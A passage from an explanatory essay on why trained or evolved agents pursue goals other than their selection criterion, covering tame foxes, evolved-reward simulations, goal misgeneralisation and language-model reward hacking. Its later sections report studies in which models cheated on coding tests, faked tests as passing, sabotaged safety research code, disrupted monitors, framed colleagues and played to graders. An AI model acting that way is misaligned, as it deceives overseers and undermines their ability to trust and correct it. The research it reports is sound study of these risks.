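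Trut disputed this criticism. In the Science News article *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she acknowledged that some of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but said they made up less than 10%. *Human Social Evolution* also describes most of the original foxes as fearful, aggressive or both.

Both sides can be right. A population in which one fox in ten is calm already contains the variants a breeder needs, and mating calm foxes together can combine them in pups that are tamer than any founder. The history undermines the idea that a breeder can create a friendly temperament from nothing in ten years, but not the finding that selecting on observed behaviour made a rare disposition common.

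The foxes are also famous for floppy ears, white patches and curled tails, though they were bred for tameness. There is only weak evidence that breeding for one trait reliably brings others like these with it. If it did, hill-climbing would have another way to produce something its designer did not ask for. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but Canadian breeders had already selected for white markings, and such differences can arise by chance in small populations. Ears stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age in 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the others. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that Lord's team used criteria so strict that they exclude nearly universal features of domestic animals. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answer that increased tameness is the only trait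 domestic animals share, and that they share it because it is part of what people mean by "domesticated".

### Tameness outside the cage

A fox that tolerates a hand in its cage might behave differently elsewhere. In 1996, two males and three females from the tame line went to Norway, where researchers kept their descendants in the same building as ordinary farm foxes and handled both groups alike. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* describes these foxes, but it provides little evidence about how tame foxes behave in new settings, because it is a study of gene activity in the brain and the cages in Norway were not a very different setting from those in Russia.

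Dogs live in a much wider range of settings, and most remain friendly to people in nearly all of them. This depends on upbringing as well as breeding. A puppy that meets no people in its first three months or so usually stays afraid of them. In the Russian foxes, selection changed the timing of the equivalent period, when young animals form social bonds, so the breeders may have partly succeeded by making the foxes readier to learn that people are safe. Upbringing can also have a considerable effect without breeding. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that some dolphins and seals can interpret human gestures after long and intensive contact with people.

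Breeding for tameness seems to leave most other motives intact. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming, concludes that domestication mainly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer and more sociable but were as motivated as before to perch and to bathe in dust. Domestic pigs still want to build nests. Farmed Arctic foxes showed the full range of parental behaviour typical of their species when researchers moved them into semi-natural enclosures. So a domestic animal in a new environment may do things that its breeders never saw and had no chance to select for or against.

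Dispositions may also fade once people stop breeding for them. Lord and her co-authors cite genetic evidence that Przewalski's horses, long thought to be the last truly wild horses and notoriously hard to tame, are feral descendants of the first domestic ones. Other researchers dispute that ancestry, and even if it is correct, natural selection in the wild would have favoured horses that kept away from people.

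The Russian breeders got the behaviour they wanted because they could watch for it, but it is harder to establish what a fox wants when it approaches a hand. It may like company, expect food, or be curious and no longer afraid. The unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones, which suggests that the tame ones were less afraid and not merely hiding their alarm. The elite foxes also sought people out, which an absence of fear alone would not explain. But a fox that enjoys being stroked might not care how the person is doing, just as Sober and Wilson's hedonistic parent gets up for the baby only to feel better. A fox that did care about the person would get the same score on the hand test. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test them in a situation where being stroked and the person's welfare no longer go together.

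## Simulations in which rewards evolve

Nobody can read a tame fox's reward function, so what the fox wants is hard to tell. In a simulation, the reward function can be a short list of numbers that researchers can compare directly with the selection criterion. These simulations have two levels. An outer search, such as simulated natural selection, picks the reward function, and a learner then tries to maximize that reward over its lifetime.

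### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls they could bump into. Agents died when they ran out of energy or health, and they received no score.

Each agent inherited two small neural networks. Its evaluation network turned what the agent saw into a single number for how good the situation was, and the weights of this network never changed during the agent's life. Its action network chose where to move. The agent inherited the action network's starting weights, then adjusted them according to the change in evaluation from one step to the next:

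r(t) = E(t) − E(t − 1)

An agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the move raised the evaluation E, and less likely if it lowered E. An agent born with a high evaluation of nearby plants would therefore learn to walk towards them, while one born with a low evaluation would learn to avoid them and would probably starve.

The agent gets feedback only from its evaluation network. *Learning and evolution*, a review of such work, suggests that evolution may turn information from an individual's senses into this kind of reinforcement signal.

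Populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that only learned or only evolved. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit. Its agents at first had to learn to approach plants, but over many generations this tendency became part of the action network's starting weights, a process biologists call the Baldwin effect.

An agent with good inborn habits needs good goals less. Mutations that damage its evaluation network do little harm as long as its inherited behaviour is right, so selection does not remove them. Ackley and Littman linked this effect, known as shielding, to the population's eventual extinction.

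Shielding lets goals drift away from fitness even if the environment stays the same, much as the upper limit on body weight drifts in Speakman's account of obesity. It also suggests that well-adapted behaviour is poor evidence of well-adapted goals.

The original paper omitted many of the settings and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt its simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. Populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Those that only evolved lasted 837, slightly less than the 864 for agents that moved at random.

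Agents that both learned and evolved again did best, but these trials stopped at 2,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about how goals evolve in the long run. The Baldwin effect and shielding had appeared in runs of millions of steps. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules raised the average for agents that did both by about 200 steps, to 1,277. This is more than three times the gain from adding evolution to learning in the neural agents.

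### Agents that learn not to mate

In the rebuilt world, reproduction follows fixed rules, so agents cannot learn to avoid it. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let agents choose whether to mate. They put 500 agents on a grid with edible and poisonous plants. When two agents agreed to mate, each gave a third of its energy to the child.

When agents learned from their gains and losses of energy, mating usually lost them more energy than any other action, so they learned to stop. The number of matings fell towards zero, and after 15,000 steps the population had nearly died out. The researchers then gave mating its own reward, which they compared to an orgasm, and the population survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because almost every action except eating had a negative reward.

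A desire for energy helped individual agents survive, but the population failed the lineage test. This required no contraceptives, only that agents could choose whether to mate and could learn that mating used energy. However, the researchers set the energy reward by hand, and selection could not change it. They suggested putting the mating reward into the genome in future work. The experiment helps explain why selection might make sex pleasant, but it does not show that a pleasure produced by selection can later stop serving fitness.

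Learning also protected agents that were bad at finding food. Many survived by standing still to save energy, without learning which plants were poisonous. In a milder world, where evolution alone could sustain a population, adding learning led to fewer matings and slower improvement in what the agents ate.

### The optimal reward problem

If researchers can choose any reward function, they can ask which one produces the fittest learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this question precise. Let A be an agent with a particular way of learning, R the set of reward functions it could have, and P a probability distribution over the environments it might be born into. The optimal reward function is

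r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here h is the history of the agent's whole life, during which it learns from reward r in an environment drawn from P, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The expectation E averages over environments and chance events within them. The agent tries to maximise r and has no access to F, while the outer search scores r by the fitness that results.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one time step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step.

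The agent has to discover where the food and water are and what to do about them. It uses Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates this estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The number α sets how fast the agent learns, r is the reward it just received, and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The last term is the best estimate among the actions b available in the new situation, s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

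The researchers searched through 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents lived for 75,000 steps. The reward function that produced the highest average fitness was:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained in that step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
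| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The search included functions that rewarded exactly what fitness counted, with one value for being fed and another for being hungry. Many other functions beat the best of these, and every one that did gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The difference that worked best was 0.04. When the difference was much larger, agents drank enough but ate too seldom.

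An agent rewarded only for eating gets no sign that a drink was useful until it eats. If it takes five steps to reach the food, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before thirst returns. An inexperienced agent that wanders for 50 steps has a chance of about 0.5%. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward at once, so it learns to drink long before it could have learned from food alone that drinking helps it eat.

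In the simulation, a reward for fitness itself was available, but the search still selected a reward function that included something else. The popular explanation that our ancestors did not want fitness because they had no concept of it would not account for this result.

Another of their worlds produces something like curiosity. It has two boxes, each of which contains food when closed. When the agent opens one, the food escapes after one step, so the agent has to eat immediately. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in that time can add to its fitness.

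The best of 54,000 reward functions in this version gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and they began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents rewarded only for being fed still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

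Real animals also explore without any immediate benefit. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that would rather explore unfamiliar places than eat, and monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Babies explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh's team conclude that motives like hunger differ from motives like curiosity only in degree, by how directly the behaviour they reward contributes to reproductive success.

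In both worlds, the researchers ran the outer search by trying every reward function on a list, not by hill-climbing. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a search modelled on evolution and also found reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did. So the advantage of such rewards does not depend on an exhaustive search.

### Why an unlimited planner would not gain

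The usefulness of the thirst penalty depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited computing power, which includes all practical agents.

An agent that knows the map but can look only three moves ahead would see no benefit in drinking if it valued only food and the food was five moves from the water. A small reward for drinking would give it a reason to drink. An agent that could look far enough ahead would drink without this reward, because it would see that it could not eat otherwise.

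More generally, let G(π) be the expected fitness of an agent that behaves according to some policy π. Any reward function r leads the agent to some policy π(r), so

max G(π(r)) ≤ max G(π)

where the left side is the best result over all reward functions and the right side is the best over all policies. An agent with unlimited ability to plan, and with correct beliefs about which environments are likely, would reach the right side if its reward were fitness itself. No other reward could improve on that, and many would make it worse. The economists' models of evolved utility imply something similar, since their added appetites correct for what individuals cannot find out.

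Giving a limited agent goals that differ from the selection criterion can therefore be a good solution for the outer search. A designer can also benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) start from this finding in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* and propose a method for adjusting the agent's goals by gradient ascent during its life.

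This does not imply that more capable agents will acquire the selection criterion as their goal. A reward that helped an agent when it planned poorly may remain after the agent learns to plan well, as people's appetites did. The outer search can remove such a reward only if the search is still running and the reward now reduces fitness enough for selection to act on it.

### Moving the agent to a different world

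To test the argument from human desires, researchers would also have to select a reward function in one world, fix it, and put an agent with that reward in a world with different rules. They would then compare its fitness with that of an agent whose reward they had selected for the new world. Singh and colleagues did not run this test, but the rules of their worlds indicate what some results would probably be.

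If thirst no longer prevented eating, the fittest agent would stay at the food and never drink. Under the best reward function in the table, eating while thirsty earns 1.0, the highest value available, so an agent that kept learning should eventually stop visiting the water. The penalty for thirst would reduce its reward only slightly, because the function gives far more weight to being fed than to avoiding thirst. Selection added a proxy but kept the criterion as the larger part of the goal, so the gap between the agent's behavior and the fittest behavior would probably close.

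The outcome could be worse if the box world changed so that food lay on the floor and the boxes stayed shut. In the original world, an agent could be fed only just after opening a box, so no agent was ever fed while both boxes were closed. A reward function could have given that state any value without affecting the agent's fitness. If the value happened to be negative, the agent might learn to avoid the food on the floor. This is the same problem as in the maze with red doors, and it arises even though the outer search had found this reward function to be the best.

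These two cases suggest that the loss in a new world depends on how much of the criterion the reward function includes and on whether the change introduces states that selection never tested. However, both are predictions from simple rules, and neither measures how large the loss usually is.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) comes closer to the necessary experiment. Its simulated agents lived in a simple ecosystem and faced threats to their survival that called for large changes in behaviour. They gave up a behaviour that was initially rewarding but turned out to harm them, and they responded appropriately to new items, because their reward functions changed while they were learning. The result is therefore encouraging for systems whose rewards can keep adapting, but less informative about a fixed, inborn taste for sugar.

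How quickly a reward function can adapt matters because the environment may keep changing. *Mimicking Evolution With Reinforcement Learning* argues that evolution slowly aligns rewards with fitness, while changes in the environment, including those the evolving agents cause, misalign them again. The records of human births show the same opposing effects of selection and environmental change.

### Selection for completing tasks

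*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when agents move from a world that rewards one kind of behaviour to a world that rewards two. Copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, which is the same for every copy. Copies that chose it reproduce, and the others do not.

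Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and that each successful copy leaves two copies. If 80% of a lineage choose the task in every generation and the rest choose good conduct, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in a task generation and 0.4 in a conduct generation. Over eight task generations and two conduct generations, it grows almost sevenfold. If 90% choose the task, it grows about 4.4 times. If all of them do, the lineage dies out in the first conduct generation.

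An individual copy that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time, while one that chose it randomly with 80% probability would succeed only 68% of the time. So selection can favour agents that do not maximise their own chance of reproducing. This qualifies the point about unlimited planners, since even a perfect planner would do badly here if it aimed to maximise its own expected number of copies instead of the long-run growth of its lineage.

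Now suppose that selection takes place in a "sandbox", a test environment that rewards only the task. The best policy there is always to choose the task, because any copy that attends to conduct reduces the lineage's growth. Completing the task is therefore a perfect proxy for growth in the sandbox. But if the lineage moves to an environment that sometimes rewards conduct, it dies out in the first generation in which conduct is rewarded.

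This result is so severe because the model assumes that a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no copies. If it left one instead, always choosing the task would be the best policy even in the mixed environment, because the gains would outweigh the occasional loss. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best division can change if copies do not all face the same reward or if reproduction is not all or nothing. The model therefore shows how a proxy can fail completely after the environment changes, but it does not show that complete failure is typical.

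Giving the agent a fixed weight for each objective prevents immediate extinction, but if the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that learns from experience how often the environment rewards each action in each situation. Its behaviour eventually matches whatever the environment rewards.

This learning can also work in the wrong direction. An agent that starts with one imaginary reward for each action and then sees conduct rewarded 100 times will choose the task about 1% of the time. If it then enters a sandbox that rewards only the task, it will choose the task 10% of the time after ten rewards and 50% after 100. Twice as much earlier experience would take about twice as long to reverse, but breaches of the rule would become more common well before the reversal. An agent that forgot its older experience would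 change faster.

Brennan and colleagues specify the possible policies in this model and compare how well they do, so the agents do not evolve internal goals. They also ran experiments with small neural networks, in which both the training target and the retention of experience affected the outcome. They do not claim that these experiments establish how deployed language models work.

### Selection on a test score

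In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of AI models, each made up of a bundle of "beliefs". Every belief had a test score, a, and a true value to the world, v. Models with higher test scores were more likely to contribute to the next generation. True value affected selection only through its correlation, ρ, with the test score.

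Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test score is positive and its true value is negative. If both quantities follow bell curves centred on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share of beliefs that score well on the test but are harmful is 25% when scores are unrelated to true value (a correlation, ρ, of zero), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the two match perfectly. In the simulations with ρ equal to zero, selection raised this share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs with bad scores but not the harmful ones that scored well.

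In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, the benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test score. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Part of this rise may come from how Eicher counted, because the 32% includes every belief with a positive score and negative value, and some beliefs from the neutral and benign clusters also fit that description.

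The name "deceptive" also overstates what the simulation's models do. They evolve to score well on the test because the criterion rewards high scores, but they do not plan, learn during their lives or hide anything from the test. Because the criterion differs from what the designers wanted, this is a problem of outer alignment, not the inner misalignment that human desires illustrate. Eicher found that deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when the evaluators improved, the tests adapted to the population, and mutation supplied new beliefs.

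## Goals that trained neural networks pick up

In the simulations of evolved rewards, researchers could read each agent's reward function from a list, but a trained neural network has no such list. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters until it scores well, and researchers learn what it pursues mainly by putting it in a new situation and watching what it does.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards. It uses gradient descent to make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. As in training on labelled pictures, the adjustment depends only on how the network handled its training examples. Two networks that behave identically on those examples, such as the door-seeker and the red-seeker in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, therefore get the same score.

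Gradient descent still favours some of these networks over others. Suppose a network in a video game predicts the reward at a particular spot as

w₁c + w₂v

where c is how strongly a coin registers in the network's input and v is how strongly a wall does. In training, the coin always lies next to the wall, with c = 1 and v = 3, and the reward there is 10. If both weights start at zero, each step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, and training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. The prediction is then exactly right. But the network would predict a reward of 1 for a coin without a wall and 9 for a wall without a coin, although the reward was always for the coin.

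### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else is worth any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The game generated many different levels, so the agent had to learn to play well rather than memorise a sequence of moves.

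The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To measure how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, they tested an agent for which the coin was invisible. The agent that could see the coin missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced where it went. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

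Varying the coin's position even a little in training made a large difference. When Langosco's team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test. When Shah's team let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The toy network above suggests why. If it is given a wall without a coin, it predicts 9 and gets 0, so gradient descent now has an error to correct.

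Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

Another approach is to let the agent keep learning in the test levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that did so pursued the coin correctly, although it received no information about rewards there.

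Another of Langosco's games resembles the human case more closely. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys, like sugar for our ancestors, were scarce and always worth having, but only for what they led to. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

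### What the coin runner wanted

"Run to the end of the level" describes what the agent did, but it might not be a goal inside the network. Langosco's team looked for such a goal in the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts how much reward is coming. Training uses these predictions to adjust the part that chooses the moves. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, which suggests that the agent values the wall at the end of the level.

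But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the spot its own critic rated highest. So the critic and the actor had learned different proxies for the coin, and the critic's ratings did not show what the agent would do.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal and if it were following fixed reactions. In a small grid, one agent reliably walked to the place where its target used to be, and the test gave a probability of at least 99.99% that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised its moves and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was about 7%. The test can therefore distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is confused.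 However, it uses only the agent's path, so it cannot show whether the network represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it. The coin runner may plan no more than a jewel beetle on a bottle does, and the researchers say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

For Shah's team, goal misgeneralisation requires only that a system could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but behaves consistently with a different one. Their clearest example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose wrongly, the agent still followed and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own score falling.

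They also found the pattern in a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The model may have had a goal of asking something before answering, but imitation of the examples would explain the behavior equally well.

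In another of their simulations, the agent itself caused the change that exposed its goal. It was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time. It kept learning, and eventually it left enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent cut down every tree, none grew back, and further learning could not help. People have similarly changed their own environment through their inventions. How much continued training can repair seems to depend on whether the first mistake is reversible.

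Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Which goal an agent ends up with

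To predict the result of training, researchers need to know which of the possible goals a network will favour. Langosco's team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to have learned to pursue the colour and not the shape. (Neither choice was wrong, since the training reward had nothing to say about gems.)

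Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. Each agent then faced every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. Shape tended to affect their choices more than colour did, the opposite of Langosco's result. The bias probably depends on details such as the game's graphics and the network's design, so it is unsafe to apply a prediction from one system to another.

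Training had never required these agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been a muddle. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and predicting that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores. But the researchers fitted scores to some of the pairs, and for about 90% of the other pairs, those scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

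An agent's first target also continued to influence it after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences. This matters for large language models because developers train them in several stages with different aims.

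A stable ranking is better evidence of something like a preference than a single run to the end of a level. Brown and Young could also predict the agents' choices with a model that used only a few hidden variables, but the experiment did not show that the networks contained anything corresponding to those variables.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Much of the recent evidence from language models concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to write a program might make the program quit before the tests run, in a way that the scoring software counts as a pass. Reward hacking begins as a problem of outer alignment, because the criterion rewards the cheat. Researchers also study what else a model learns from being rewarded for cheating.

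In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a language model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them. Then they trained it with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, in which the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

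Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from cheating. The second was to make its later safety training more varied. Safety training that used only ordinary chat improved the model's behaviour in chat but not in tasks where it acted on its own. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

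The success of inoculation prompting suggests that reward alone did not determine what the model learned. The model was rewarded for the same cheating with and without the new instructions, but it generalised differently depending on whether cheating went against its instructions. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to act like a character who would do that, and such characters in its training text also lie and sabotage. This would be a change inside the network, but we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the model acquired a lasting goal or a tendency to play a part.

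The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models and tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat in most runs when their instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them. When the models had only read about the cheats in about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved. In one test, a model could try to disrupt a system that was going to monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

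| Model and training run | Average over six tests | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Two runs of the same model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one framed the colleague much more often than the other. Most of the misbehaviour came from a single test, whereas a model that had become generally malicious would be expected to misbehave more widely. Two of the four models behaved worse after reading the documents, before they had received any reward for cheating, so reward did not cause part of the effect. Inoculation prompting gave unclear results, and some of the worst behaviour occurred in models that had received it.

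In a later experiment, researchers left out both the documents and the hints. They trained gpt-oss-120b and another large model, Kimi K2.5, on a wide variety of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both models came to cheat frequently, and gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But the training barely changed their results on tests of character and wider misbehaviour. In unfamiliar tasks, the models cheated unevenly and often missed exploits that a determined cheat would have looked for. The researchers concluded that the models had acquired a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive.

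Models also differ in how far learned exploits carry over to new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

Anthropic's result shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to commit sabotage, while the later work suggests that it often doesn't. The published record may overstate the risk, since researchers report several earlier failed attempts that nobody published. But results from open models on simpler tasks may be a poor guide to what happens in a large company's training.

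### Models that aim at the grader

A model that has received many rewards could also learn to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do what they intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers used documents because a capable model might not believe such a claim in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test. They then gave both copies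 a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If b is how often a copy breaks the promise, the measure is

gap = b(grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty) − b(grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion)

The gap is negative if the model follows the leadership and positive if it follows the grader. If the documents only made promises more salient to the model, both copies would change in the same way and the gap would stay near zero.

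They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87% of the time under the first and 9% under the second, a gap of 78 points. In simpler tests about coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while that of other authorities changed comparatively little.

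To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. They also tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. For one choice of coding style, the gap in gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points, while Kimi's changed far less. So training in reward hacking can make a model much more attentive to graders, even if the model doesn't become malicious.

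This is the strongest evidence so far that reward can give a language model something like a goal of its own. The researchers changed only what the model believed, and its behaviour changed to match, much as a thirsty person walks to a different room after hearing that the water is there. The evidence is still only behavioural, and it doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

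A model that aims at its grader's judgement has a different kind of goal from a taste for sugar, because that judgement is what training selects for. The model is more like a person who wants to leave as many descendants as possible than like a couple using contraception. This is still a problem for its developers, because the grader is an imperfect measure of what they wanted and because nobody knows what the model will do when there is no grader.

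Some models mention their grade in their written reasoning. In one of Højmark's examples, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. Apollo Research found that reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised became more common during the training of o3 and newer models. But a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does, and a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

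### Evidence from inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its inner workings, so researchers need to examine a trained network itself to find out whether it is one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to doing this. It studies an agent that learned to play a box-pushing puzzle game without a built-in planning procedure. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activity, to detect where the agent would move and where it would push the boxes. They then used what the probes had found to write a different plan into the network.

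When the researchers altered the plan for the agent's own route, the agent carried out the new plan in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. Changes based on untrained probes worked in about 30% of cases. Altering the plan for a box succeeded in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for changes based on untrained probes. If the agent had only been reacting to each position, these changes should not have produced sensible new behaviour, so the network's internal plans help to cause what it does.

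A plan is a way of reaching a goal, so this does not yet show that an agent has picked up the wrong goal. To test that in the coin runner, researchers would have to find the part of the network that represents its destination and change it from the end of the level to, for example, the nearest monster. If the agent then used all its skill to reach monsters in many kinds of levels, it would have an internal goal that directed its abilities. If it only became clumsy, "run right" was probably a habit spread throughout the network.

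The equivalent test in a language model would be to find its representation of what the grader wants and alter it without retraining the model on documents. Some of the tools for this exist. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic used a monitor of internal activity to detect awareness of graders in Claude Opus 4.8, and found it in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without having its approval as a goal, just as most people who know about genetic fitness do not try to maximise it.

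### Correcting what training produced

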